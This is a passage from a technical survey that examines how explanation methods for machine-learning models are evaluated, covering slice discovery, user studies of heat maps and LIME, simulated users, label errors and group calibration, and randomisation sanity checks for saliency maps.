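These lists are as long as the training set, so the method, InfEmbed, compresses them. It computes a short vector $\mu(z)$ for each example such that the influence of a training example $z'$ on a test example $z$ is approximately $\mu(z')\cdot\mu(z)$. Then it clusters the test examples by their vectors. If one considers only the last layer and ignores second derivatives, two examples count as similar when

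$$(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\;\times\; h\cdot h'$$

is large. As in TracIn's last-layer score, $p$ stands for the predicted probabilities, $y$ for the label and $h$ for the features entering the layer. The first factor compares the two prediction errors and the second compares the network's features. So InfEmbed groups similar inputs with similar errors, much as Domino does, but derives the rule from the training process.

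On Domino's own benchmark, InfEmbed had higher precision than Domino in eight of the nine combinations of data type and fault. For rare slices in photographs, InfEmbed scored 0.65 and Domino 0.40. The exception was noisy labels in brain recordings, where InfEmbed scored 0.81 and Domino 0.90. The main comparison leaves out the confusion-matrix baseline that had beaten Domino on correlation slices. In a partial replication of SpotCheck, InfEmbed had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (0.91 against 0.85) but also a higher false discovery rate (0.15 against 0.07). Wang and colleagues report that InfEmbed's slices are more coherent than Domino's, but they measure coherence with the quantity that InfEmbed minimises.

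The method searches for "slice opponents", the training examples that most increase the total loss on a slice. In one slice, an ImageNet classifier had misclassified both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The strongest opponents all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. A developer probably wouldn't have guessed this connection from the class names.

Their experiment with news articles shows how little such slices can resemble natural groups. The classifier sorted 7,600 test articles into four topics and made 475 errors. InfEmbed returned nine slices containing 452 articles, on which accuracy was only 3 percent, so the slices must contain about 438 of the errors, or 92 percent. In one slice, the model had labelled every article "world", though all were about business. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model does this whenever a text names a country. This is plausible, but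 the slice can't confirm it because it leaves out the business articles that name a country and that the model got right. In effect, the method sorted the errors by type, which a confusion matrix already does in part.

To test a failure with a known cause, they went back to the hand radiographs and added a tag, stripes or a blur to every training image of the "mid-puberty" class. The test images had none of these signals. For all three signals, InfEmbed returned a slice of misclassified mid-puberty test images, even for the blur, which heat maps had failed to reveal. But the failing group was an ordinary class, so a table of accuracy by class would also have shown it.

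The opponents were more informative. About 80 percent of them were mid-puberty training images. Training images usually help a model with test images of the same class, so finding them among the most harmful suggests that something is wrong with them. But every mid-puberty training image carried the signal, so the result can't show whether the harm came from the signal or from something else peculiar to those images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the user must still work out which feature of the opponents causes the errors.

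Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that methods such as Domino take their descriptions from a separate language model, which may have nothing to do with how the tested model reasons. They work with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Their method selects the concepts that contribute most to the errors, clusters the errors by the model's scores for these concepts, and explains each cluster by the concepts that most affect membership in it. To select concepts, it computes

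$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D\big(\hat y_{c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat y\big) + \hat c_i\, D\big(\hat y_{c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat y\big).$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability of concept $i$, and $D$ measures how much the class probabilities change when someone sets the concept to 0 or 1 by hand.

This ties the explanation to the model's own computation, but it only works for models of this design, whose training requires concept labels. The score may also miss some errors. If the model assigns a 99 percent probability to a picture showing a forest, setting "forest" to 1 changes almost nothing, and the large effect of setting it to 0 gets a weight of only 1 percent. A concept may therefore score low if the model detects it with confidence but is wrong to rely on it. Konforti and colleagues argue that errors in such models usually come from mispredicted concepts, but the Waterbirds networks failed because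 they gave too much weight to the background, which they may have recognised correctly. They report that CB-SLICE recovers well-known biases better than earlier methods, so this weakness may matter little in practice.

### Language models and cheaper group labels

Other recent methods let language models propose the groups. *GH-ESD* (2025) deals with object detection and segmentation, where a failure often depends on how objects are arranged in a scene. A language model suggests hypotheses about such failures, a vision-language model finds the matching cases, and a statistical analysis of the errors checks each hypothesis. The method can find only failures suggested by the language model or the visual evidence.

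A developer can also ask people for a small number of group labels. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied the classification of toxic comments, where a model may do badly on one slice of the data, such as comments about a particular demographic group. Their program chooses which errors to show an annotator, who says whether they belong to the same slice. On several slices, asking the annotator about the most uncertain cases gave competitive accuracy with 2 to 10 percent of the available labels. If this holds more widely, an explanation method that removes the need for group labels saves less work than labelling the whole dataset would take.

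Worst-group accuracy after repair has changed little on the old testbeds since 2019. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports 91.2 percent on Waterbirds, about the same as group DRO reached in 2019, and 91.4 percent on CelebA, which is 2.5 points higher than group DRO. The paper also combines its method with EIIL, which infers groups, to repair models without group labels.

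### Comparisons that would test the explanation

Researchers could test whether an explanation method can replace group labels by repairing the same faulty model several times with the same procedure and changing only the source of the groups. The groups would come from the true labels, the explanation method, or a simple rule, such as selecting the examples that the model gets wrong. Suppose worst-group accuracy is 91 percent with the true labels, 90 percent with the explanation method and 87 percent with the simple rule. Researchers could then credit the explanation method with the three-point gain over the simple rule. Every version should get the same amount of human help, and none should use group labels for tuning. Tuning without group labels would change current practice, since Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods tune on group-labelled data.

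Researchers could reuse Domino's three planted causes to test whether an explanation method can diagnose a failure. The method would have to identify whether a model fails on a slice because the slice is rare, because the model relies on a misleading correlation, or because the labels are wrong. The researchers would then apply the remedy for the cause it identifies and compare the improvement with what the other two remedies achieve for the same effort. An explanation that identifies the cause should lead to the best remedy more often than guessing does.

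Delzer and Bender come closest to the comparison of group labels. They compared three correction methods based on explanations with group DRO and DFR. One of the three is Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation. The other two use a concept direction for the spurious signal. One removes that direction from the network's internal features, and the other penalises the network for being sensitive to it. They ran every method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy's heat-map clusters.

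The methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two. This is the best evidence so far that explanations can help repair biased models, though the comparison somewhat disadvantages group DRO. Group DRO was designed for training a model, but Delzer and Bender applied it to a model that was already biased so that all methods would start from the same place. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation also depends on a teacher's judgements, and a fair comparison should count these as human help, just as it counts group labels.

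Their validation data had the same imbalance as their training data, as it would in most real projects. They found that choosing between models and tuning them became unreliable with so few examples from the small groups. If a validation set contains five waterbirds on land, one more correct answer raises the measured accuracy on that group by 20 points. This problem doesn't show up on the Waterbirds benchmark, because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately split each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds in its validation and test sets.

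## Do people find the faults when they are given the explanations?

Most of the tests so far score an explanation by calculation, without asking anyone to use it. The structural similarity index, for example, compares two heat maps as images. A high score shows that the map highlights a hospital tag, but not that a person using the map would reject the model. To do that, the person must notice the highlighted tag, realise that the model may be using it, and judge that a sound model would not.

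### What a user study has to control for

Suppose 80 percent of participants reject a faulty model after seeing heat maps. If 75 percent also reject a sound model, the maps mainly made people suspicious of both models. If 78 percent reject the faulty model after seeing only its predictions, the maps added little. And if the researchers mentioned hospital tags beforehand, participants only had to check for a fault they already suspected, which is easier than finding one unprompted.

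A sound study therefore needs a fault that participants don't know about, a faultless model for comparison, and a group that sees no explanations. If $R$ is the share of participants who reject a model, the benefit of the explanation is

$$\big(R_{\text{faulty}}^{\text{expl}} - R_{\text{sound}}^{\text{expl}}\big) - \big(R_{\text{faulty}}^{\text{none}} - R_{\text{sound}}^{\text{none}}\big).$$

Rejection rates of 80 and 50 percent with explanations differ by 30 points, and rates of 60 and 45 percent without them differ by 15, so the benefit of the explanations is 15 points.

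### From huskies to dog breeds

*Why Should I Trust You?* reports the best-known favourable result. Its classifier, which labelled pictures as huskies or wolves, predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right but mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

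These are large changes, even for a small group. But the students saw only a flawed classifier, so LIME might have lowered their trust in a good one too. There was also no control group that answered the questions twice without explanations. Twelve students had thought of snow from the pictures alone, and some of the others might have done so on a second look.

Another experiment in the same paper did include a better model. Paid online workers compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One used features such as authors' names and message headers, while the researchers had removed many such features from the other's training data. The first classifier scored higher on the original test data (94.0 against 88.6 percent) but lower on new web pages (57.3 against 69.0 percent). Workers were good at choosing the one that did better on the new pages, whether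 the explanations came from LIME or a simpler method. In a third experiment, workers deleted words that seemed irrelevant from the worse classifier's explanations. Three rounds of deletion, each taking under four minutes, made it considerably more accurate on the new pages. Again, no group worked without explanations. The fault was also easy to recognise, because an author's name is not evidence of a post's topic.

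In a harder task, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breed and a heat map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model was sound, the second had a reset final layer, the third was trained on random labels, and the fourth was trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas. In a fifth condition, the sound model classified breeds absent from its training data.

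Participants rejected the model with the reset layer, the model with random labels, and the fault-free model on unfamiliar breeds. Their main reason was that the predictions were wrong, which they could see with little help from the heat maps. The label fault was also far more severe than in the computer experiment, where only a tenth of the labels were wrong.

The background model is the more informative case. The test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so its predictions probably looked fine. These are the average ratings:

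| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Background model | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Participants rated the background model well below the sound one when they saw gradient maps or SmoothGrad, but slightly above it when they saw Integrated Gradients. Yet in the paper's test with birds and dogs, Integrated Gradients had the highest strict similarity score of all 15 methods, 0.70. The two tests used different networks and pictures, but a developer who chose among these three methods by that score would have picked the one that least helped people recognize the faulty model.

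Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants relied mainly on the model's predictions. That fits the other faults better than the background fault, because most participants who rated the background model said the heat map had not highlighted what they expected. But every group saw heat maps, and a Newfoundland pasted onto sand dunes may look suspicious without one, so it is hard to know how much the maps contributed.

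In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues included such a group. Their 200 participants ranged from machine-learning researchers to people with no knowledge of the field, and again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. These are the median ratings:

| | Uninformed: sound model | Uninformed: faulty model | Informed: sound model | Informed: faulty model |
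|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for uninformed participants, who never clearly rejected the faulty model, and that only TCAV was effective for informed ones. Requiring clear rejection is a strict standard. With either SmoothGrad or TCAV, uninformed participants' median rating was one point lower for the faulty model than for the sound one, while there was no difference with predictions alone. This is some help, because a doubtful developer may investigate further, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how much. Training-point ranking seems to have made uninformed participants more doubtful about both models without helping them tell the two apart.

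The ratings also don't directly measure whether anyone found the signal. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies called a model fit to deploy even when they knew it was biased. Some of the participants who recommended the faulty dog-breed model may also have noticed the signal and not minded it. Asking participants what the model was using, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, would have been better.

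### Why the husky study came out better

Snow was an unusually obvious signal because it covers much of a picture and the classifier used little else. Almost half of the students guessed it without help. A blurred background or a small hospital tag is harder to notice.

The students also had more information than the participants in the dog-breed studies. Nobody told them about the snow, but both errors among the ten pictures were clues to it, and the researchers asked directly how the classifier told the animals apart. Their courses had probably taught them about spurious correlations. The participants in the dog-breed studies had to decide whether to recommend a model, which is a more general question, and many in the 2022 study knew little about machine learning.

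Ribeiro and colleagues also compared students' answers only with those the same students had given a few minutes earlier, before seeing explanations, while the 2022 study included a sound model and a group without explanations for comparison. In both studies, explanations made people more doubtful about a faulty model, so the results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Repeating the husky study with a second classifier that ignores snow and a group that answers twice without explanations could show how much of the fall from 10 to 3 was due to LIME.

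The explanation method may also have affected whether people found the faults. LIME highlights whole segments of a picture, which are probably easier to read than the scattered pixels of a gradient map. Neither dog-breed study tested LIME with people.

### Explanations against plain examples

Sixt and colleagues tested whether explanations help people more than looking at a model's inputs and outputs. They generated pictures of two block animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They made the animals' colour and block shape correlate with the class, and left the background and posture unrelated to it.

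The researchers changed one attribute at a time to find out what their network had learned. Changing the legs reversed 41.7 percent of its predictions, while changing the colour reversed 7.1 percent, the shape 3.9 percent and the background 2.6 percent. The background's effect had no consistent direction, so they counted the background as irrelevant.

They then recruited 240 people online, all with academic degrees, and analysed the answers of the 192 who had understood the task. Each participant saw one of three displays and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The baseline display was a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the network's output. The second display consisted of counterfactuals, pictures altered to change the output. The network was invertible: it turned a picture $x$ into features $z = \varphi(x)$, computed the score $w^\top z +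 b$, and could turn features back into a picture. The researchers could therefore raise the score by a chosen amount and see what changed:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad \text{change in score} = \alpha\, w^\top w .$$

The third display showed concepts that a program had found in the network, with example pictures and the matching regions highlighted. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, and guessing would give 50%.

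| | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain examples | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
| Concepts | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and plain examples was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias but caused more false alarms about the background. In the counterfactual pictures, the background changed about a tenth as much as the colour, and 12 participants took this slight change as a sign that the background mattered.

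People who saw the concepts did worse than chance, so the concepts must have misled them. About 81 percent thought the irrelevant background was relevant, and 68 percent thought colour was irrelevant. The highlighted regions often covered the entire animal, so participants couldn't tell whether the network was responding to its colour, shape or posture.

Some participants also expected a relevant feature to predict the class in every picture. They saw blue animals in both classes and concluded that colour didn't matter, even though blue made Peeky more likely. A developer could make the same mistake with any signal that is correlated with the label but doesn't determine it.

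The study had no faultless model, but the irrelevant attributes also revealed false alarms. The researchers named the five attributes, so participants did not have to think of colour themselves. A developer looking for an unknown signal has a harder task, so the scores for plain examples and counterfactuals are probably higher than such a developer would achieve.

The simple alternative to an explanation for finding subgroups on which a model does badly is a random sample of its errors. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) compared such samples with slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. The model was an ordinary network trained on MS COCO photographs, with no planted faults. Fifteen computer-science students each saw 12 sets of 20 pictures and described the group on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza.

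The researchers then looked for new pictures that fitted each description. If $D$ is the set of all pictures of the object and $\Phi$ the set of those that fit, a description counted as correct when

$$\mathrm{acc}(D) - \mathrm{acc}(\Phi) > 0.2 ,$$

that is, when the model was more than 20 percentage points less accurate on the described group. They estimated both accuracies from samples, and found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

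Descriptions were correct 35 percent of the time when based on random errors, 49 percent with PlaneSpot and 73 percent with Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, and even that result needs repeating because the study had just 15 participants. PlaneSpot had found more planted blind spots than Domino in the automated tests by Plumb and colleagues, but it did no better than Domino here, where people had to interpret the slices.

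Johnson and colleagues also tested the common assumption that a coherent slice is a good one. For each slice from the two algorithms, participants marked the pictures that matched their description. The number they marked barely correlated with the size of the accuracy gap (0.08). Even when at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, only 60 percent of the descriptions were correct, about the same as the 61 percent for all descriptions of these slices. A slice may contain only the pictures in a group that the model gets wrong, as Plumb and colleagues had warned.

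People often disagreed about what a slice showed. Three participants described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only a quarter of the slices and all different for 30 percent. So when a paper relies on a method's inventors to describe its slices, it gives only weak evidence that other people would describe them the same way. Several participants asked for more pictures to check their descriptions, which would be a sensible addition to these tools.

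### Simulated users

Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000 on their studies, including pilots and software, to test two explanation methods on one dataset. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a cheaper first step called SimEvals, in which an algorithm does the participant's task.

The researcher chooses a question with a known answer, such as whether a model's training data contained a certain error. They assemble many cases, each with the information that a participant would see, including the explanation. They train an algorithm, usually another machine-learning model, on some of these cases to predict the answer, and measure its accuracy on the rest. They repeat this for each explanation method. If the algorithm is much more accurate with one method's explanations than with another's, those explanations contain more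 usable information about the answer.

To study a question about a whole model, the researcher must train many models, some on sound data and some on faulty data, because with a single model every case would have the same answer. Chen and colleagues did this for two data errors: missing values filled in with the feature's average, and redundant features. They also simulated two other tasks, predicting a model's output and predicting whether the output would rise if one feature increased. They report that on all three tasks, when two explanation methods differed significantly in the simulation, people's results with them differed similarly.

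A later test, in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), provides weaker support. It compared SimEvals with an existing user study on fraud detection, and neither found a statistically significant difference between three explanation methods. But small samples limited the power of the comparison, and two tests can easily both find no difference.

SimEvals can help researchers decide which methods are worth testing on people. If an algorithm learns nothing useful from thousands of explanations, a person who sees 20 will probably not do better, unless they know something the algorithm doesn't, such as that snow is not part of a wolf. An algorithm's success is harder to interpret, because the algorithm could learn to ignore tiny background changes in counterfactuals that some of Sixt's participants thought mattered. Chen and colleagues leave out cognitive biases and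 intend their method to inform user studies, not replace them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, says that replacing people with simulations is not yet realistic.

For the canonical faults, the algorithm learns from cases labelled "faulty" and "sound", so it is given examples of the fault it has to find. This makes it more like a participant who knows about the hospital tag than one who doesn't. SimEvals can therefore test whether an explanation contains evidence of a known kind of fault, but not whether it would lead someone to suspect a fault they had never considered.

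A language model could in principle be used to simulate the uninformed user, because it can answer an open question without training on labelled faults. The 2022 survey mentions early attempts to simulate people's written answers with language models, some surprisingly lifelike. Before relying on such a simulation, researchers should check that it reproduces people's mistakes as well as their correct judgements. Sixt and colleagues' concept display would be a good test, because participants mostly got the relevant attributes wrong when they used it, so a simulated user who identified them correctly would be a poor model of those participants.

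## Does passing one test predict passing another?

Most of the studies so far tested methods on one fault at a time. There is good evidence that the faults often occur together and can cause each other, but little evidence that a method that reveals one fault will also reveal the others.

### How one fault causes another

A spurious signal causes errors where its correlation with the label does not hold, which is why models trained in the ordinary way do badly on images of waterbirds on land. Wrong labels can also create a spurious signal. Suppose annotators mark 30 percent of the toxic comments in one dialect as harmless and label all other comments correctly. The dialect then helps to predict "harmless" in the training data, although it has nothing to do with toxicity. A model that learns this will miss toxic comments in that dialect, so the wrong labels have led to both a spurious signal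 and poor performance on a subgroup.

Label errors can also harm small groups more when they are spread evenly. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, measured this with calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. They sorted predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

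$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big|,$$

where conf is the average confidence in a bin and acc the accuracy. They first kept the model fixed and flipped up to 30 percent of the test labels at random. On a task of predicting income, flipping 10 percent changed the calibration error by at least 20 percent, for example from 0.050 to 0.060. The text calls this dataset Adult, but the paper's list of datasets contains ACSIncome instead.

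The smallest group's calibration error changed more than the largest group's. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the large effect that even a few flips can have in a small group, but uniform flipping makes the same share of labels wrong in every group, on average. For example, if predictions have a confidence of 90 percent and 90 percent of them are correct, flipping a tenth of the labels lowers the measured accuracy to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, whether there are 100 predictions or 10,000. The difference between groups must therefore have another source, which could be chance variation in small groups, different levels of confidence, or a lower initial calibration error that turns the same absolute change into a larger percentage.

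Group size matters more directly in training. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the model still has 90,000 correctly labeled examples from a group of 100,000, but only 180 from a group of 200. In the experiments, flipping 5 percent of the training labels significantly changed the small groups' calibration.

Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels did not solve this, because they can work for most of the data and still work poorly for one group. The researchers tried three of them on a version of CIFAR-10 in which 30 percent of the images formed a minority group. Calibration for the majority stayed good until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority got worse even when few labels were wrong.

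### Ranking labels by their effect on a group

Adebayo and colleagues also adapted the influence function to find the wrong labels that harm a particular group. They replaced the loss on a single test example with a metric $G$, such as calibration error, computed over a set $S$ of test cases from the group:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, S) = -\nabla_\theta G(S)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i).$$

Only the first factor is new. It describes how a shift in the parameters affects the group.

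A second version replaces $\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i)$ with $\nabla_y\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i)$ to estimate the effect of changing the example's label. For logistic regression, the loss gradient is $(p-y)x$, so its derivative with respect to the label is $-x$. Two identical inputs with opposite labels then get the same score, unless the program also accounts for the direction in which each label can change, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

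The researchers tested the two rankings by flipping 10 to 30 percent of the training labels and counting the flipped labels among the top 50 examples. They report a 10 to 40 percent improvement over rankings that ignore the group metric.

This score measures how well the ranking finds wrong labels, so a wrong label counts as a hit even if it hardly affects the group, and a correctly labelled example counts as a miss even if it harms the group. Another experiment came closer to testing the benefit for groups. With 20 percent of the labels wrong, the researchers reversed the labels of the top 20 percent of the ranking and trained a logistic regression for one more pass. Calibration improved for every group, and most for the smallest. Reversing the same number of labels from an ordinary influence ranking would show how much of this improvement came from targeting the group.

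Ranking by training loss did badly in the top-50 test, and the researchers suggest this is because models memorise wrong labels. That explanation is unlikely for the logistic regression that Adebayo used in the thesis version of the experiment, because a linear model with 10 features cannot memorise the labels of the 195,665 people in the income dataset. More probably, the model had too few features to predict many correctly labelled people well, so they also had a high loss.

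### The families compared

The evidence on the main families of methods is uneven:

| Method family | Spurious signal | Wrong labels | Worst-served subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Highlights a visible tag in images that carry it, but often for sound models too; mostly misses blur | Maps look much the same with right and wrong labels | Little direct evidence; clusters of heat maps can supply groups for repair, with mixed results |
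| Concept activation | Detects the tag and stripes if the user names them; misses blur | No evidence | No evidence for TCAV; a related method for concept bottleneck models recovers known biases |
| Training-point ranking | Ranks training images with the signal highly, even for blur, if the test image carries it | Finds planted errors far better than chance, but less well after the network memorises them | Groups similar errors and identifies harmful training examples |
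| Slice discovery | Domino named 41 percent of planted correlation slices in photographs | Domino named 39 percent of slices with many wrong labels, but not the individual labels | Domino found 36 percent of planted slices across photographs, X-rays and brain recordings |

Training-point ranking has succeeded on the widest range of tests, but different versions of it succeeded on different tests. Self-influence finds wrong labels without a test example, while finding a spurious signal requires a test image that contains it. A developer who chose self-influence because it finds wrong labels would have little evidence about how well it finds spurious signals such as hospital tags.

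Some of the differences in the table arise because the methods produce different kinds of output. But even attribution methods with the same kind of output can do well on one test and badly on another. Guided Backpropagation is the best-documented example.

### Guided Backpropagation and the randomised-weight test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a heat map can help debug a model only if it depends on what the model has learned. In a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. To check this for deep networks, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. After each step, they compared the new heat map with the original. The maps should change a great deal, because a network with random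 weights has lost what it learned.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so those methods passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back from the class score to the pixels, produced nearly the same map throughout and failed. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. The researchers concluded that methods that fail the test cannot support model debugging.

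The outline of a bird remained visible in Integrated Gradients maps even after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores changed, and when they took signs into account, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. Someone judging the maps by eye could miss this change.

Adebayo later extended the test to 17 attribution methods and found the same insensitivity to upper layers in several others that modify the backward pass. He cites a 2019 proof by Sixt and co-authors that such methods converge to a matrix of rank one, which means that the starting signal affects the strength of the map but not its pattern. A simplified example with only positive weights illustrates this. Suppose every layer multiplies the signal by

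$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Over four layers, a starting signal of $(1,0)$ becomes $(2,1)$, $(5,4)$, $(14,13)$ and then $(41,40)$. The opposite signal, $(0,1)$, ends at $(40,41)$. These results are almost indistinguishable, so the starting signal from the top of the network hardly affects the outcome.

By this test, Guided Backpropagation should be useless for finding a spurious signal. Yet it matched the ideal explanation best when Adebayo and his co-authors tested four methods on known hospital tags. It was also the most prone to false alarms, so perhaps it highlights any conspicuous tag, whether or not the model uses it. One can check this by subtracting its match with the ideal explanation for sound models from its match for faulty ones. These differences come from the scores in Adebayo's thesis:

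| Task with the tag | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand radiographs | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Knee radiographs | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Dog breeds | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Guided Backpropagation has the largest difference on two tasks and almost the largest on the third. The gaps are small, and some could be due to chance, but its maps did respond to the model. This may be because the faulty networks also differed from the sound ones in their lower layers, where a network might detect the edges of a tag.

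*Explainable machine Learning is reading tea leaves* also uses Guided Backpropagation as a case study and, citing Denain and Steinhardt, calls it effective for detecting "stark" spurious signals. This is somewhat generous, because Guided Backpropagation detected only two of the four networks trained on printed numbers, which Denain and Steinhardt counted as subtle anomalies. The tag experiments support the claim better.

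In another test from the 2018 paper, the researchers shuffled all the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Gradient maps differed substantially between the two networks, so they passed. However, they did not reveal individual wrong labels in the bird-and-dog experiment, which shows that a method can be sensitive to labels in general without showing which ones are wrong.

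### Objections to the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task distorted the 2018 results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it, and a random network may well respond to it too. The two maps can then look alike even if the method depends on the model. ImageNet photographs, which often show one object in the centre, may cause the same problem.

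They express this as confounding in a causal graph. The task $T$ influences both the trained model $M_t$ and the images $x$, and the model and image together determine the heat map $S$. To isolate the effect of the model, one has to compare the trained model with a random model $M'$ across tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x).$$

The 2018 test used only natural tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should rely on a part of the image that a random network would not favour. In one, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for the random one. It also passed the test on digits with added shapes, where the network had to recognise either the digit or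 the shape.

Yona and Greenfeld's examples refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. But the method still fails the original test on ordinary photographs, so the examples don't show that it is safe to use there. They also compared the maps by eye rather than with similarity scores. They conclude that the revised test gives no reason to prefer ordinary gradients or Guided Backpropagation, since both pass, and that it may be too weak to separate the many existing methods.

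Binder and co-authors raise a different objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and strongly active features in them are still likely to contribute strongly to the output, so even a good method should produce somewhat similar maps before and after randomisation. They also show that uninformative maps can score well, because random noise changes completely every time. Binder helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, some versions of which fail the test, but the argument about noise is hard to dispute.

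Surveys can repeat the original conclusion without mentioning these objections. For example, when discussing the test, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes Guided Backpropagation as independent of the model's parameters and training data.

### Plausible explanations from random networks

Explanations other than heat maps can also look convincing for a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "activity" related to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

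Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from BERT, a language model, with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its internal values for each sentence. Several components of these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal values, also predicted the sentiment better than expected from a network that had learned nothing.

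This is partly because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still pick up traces of words such as "awful". The probe correctly detects this information, but its success does not show that the network learned about sentiment or used the information.

The researchers cite similar failures of methods that search a network for concepts or circuits, and trace many of them to non-identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if different parameters $\theta \neq \theta'$ always imply different distributions of the data, $P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$. Many questions about neural networks are not identifiable, because several explanations fit the same observations. For example, if every pre-puberty radiograph carries a hospital tag and no other image does, "the model uses the tag" and "the model uses the bones" may both fit all its predictions. Removing the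 tag from those radiographs or adding it to other images can distinguish between the two explanations.

Their first remedy is to apply the same method to a copy of the network with random weights and treat the result as the null hypothesis. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They still call this test a "very low bar" and want researchers to test explanations against more meaningful alternatives. For a spurious signal, a suitable alternative is a network trained without the signal, as in the comparisons by Adebayo and his co-authors and by Denain and Steinhardt. Beating a random network only shows that the explanation reflects something the model learned, which might have nothing to do with the spurious signal.

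### A method tested on all three faults

Few researchers have tested one method on all three faults. Adebayo did so with model guiding, a method he introduces in his thesis for correcting a trained model with the help of an expert, such as a radiologist.

The expert first lists the concepts that matter for the task and annotates an "audit set" of 25 to 150 examples. For each example, the expert gives the correct label, the value of each concept, whether the concept should count for the output, against it or not at all, and a confidence score. A program then converts the network into a concept bottleneck model with a linear output layer. Finally, it searches for small changes $\delta_i$ to the training labels, and for new parameters $\theta$, that minimise

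$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(x_i, y_i+\delta_i;\theta) + \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m c_j\,\ell(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j;\theta) + D(\theta).$$

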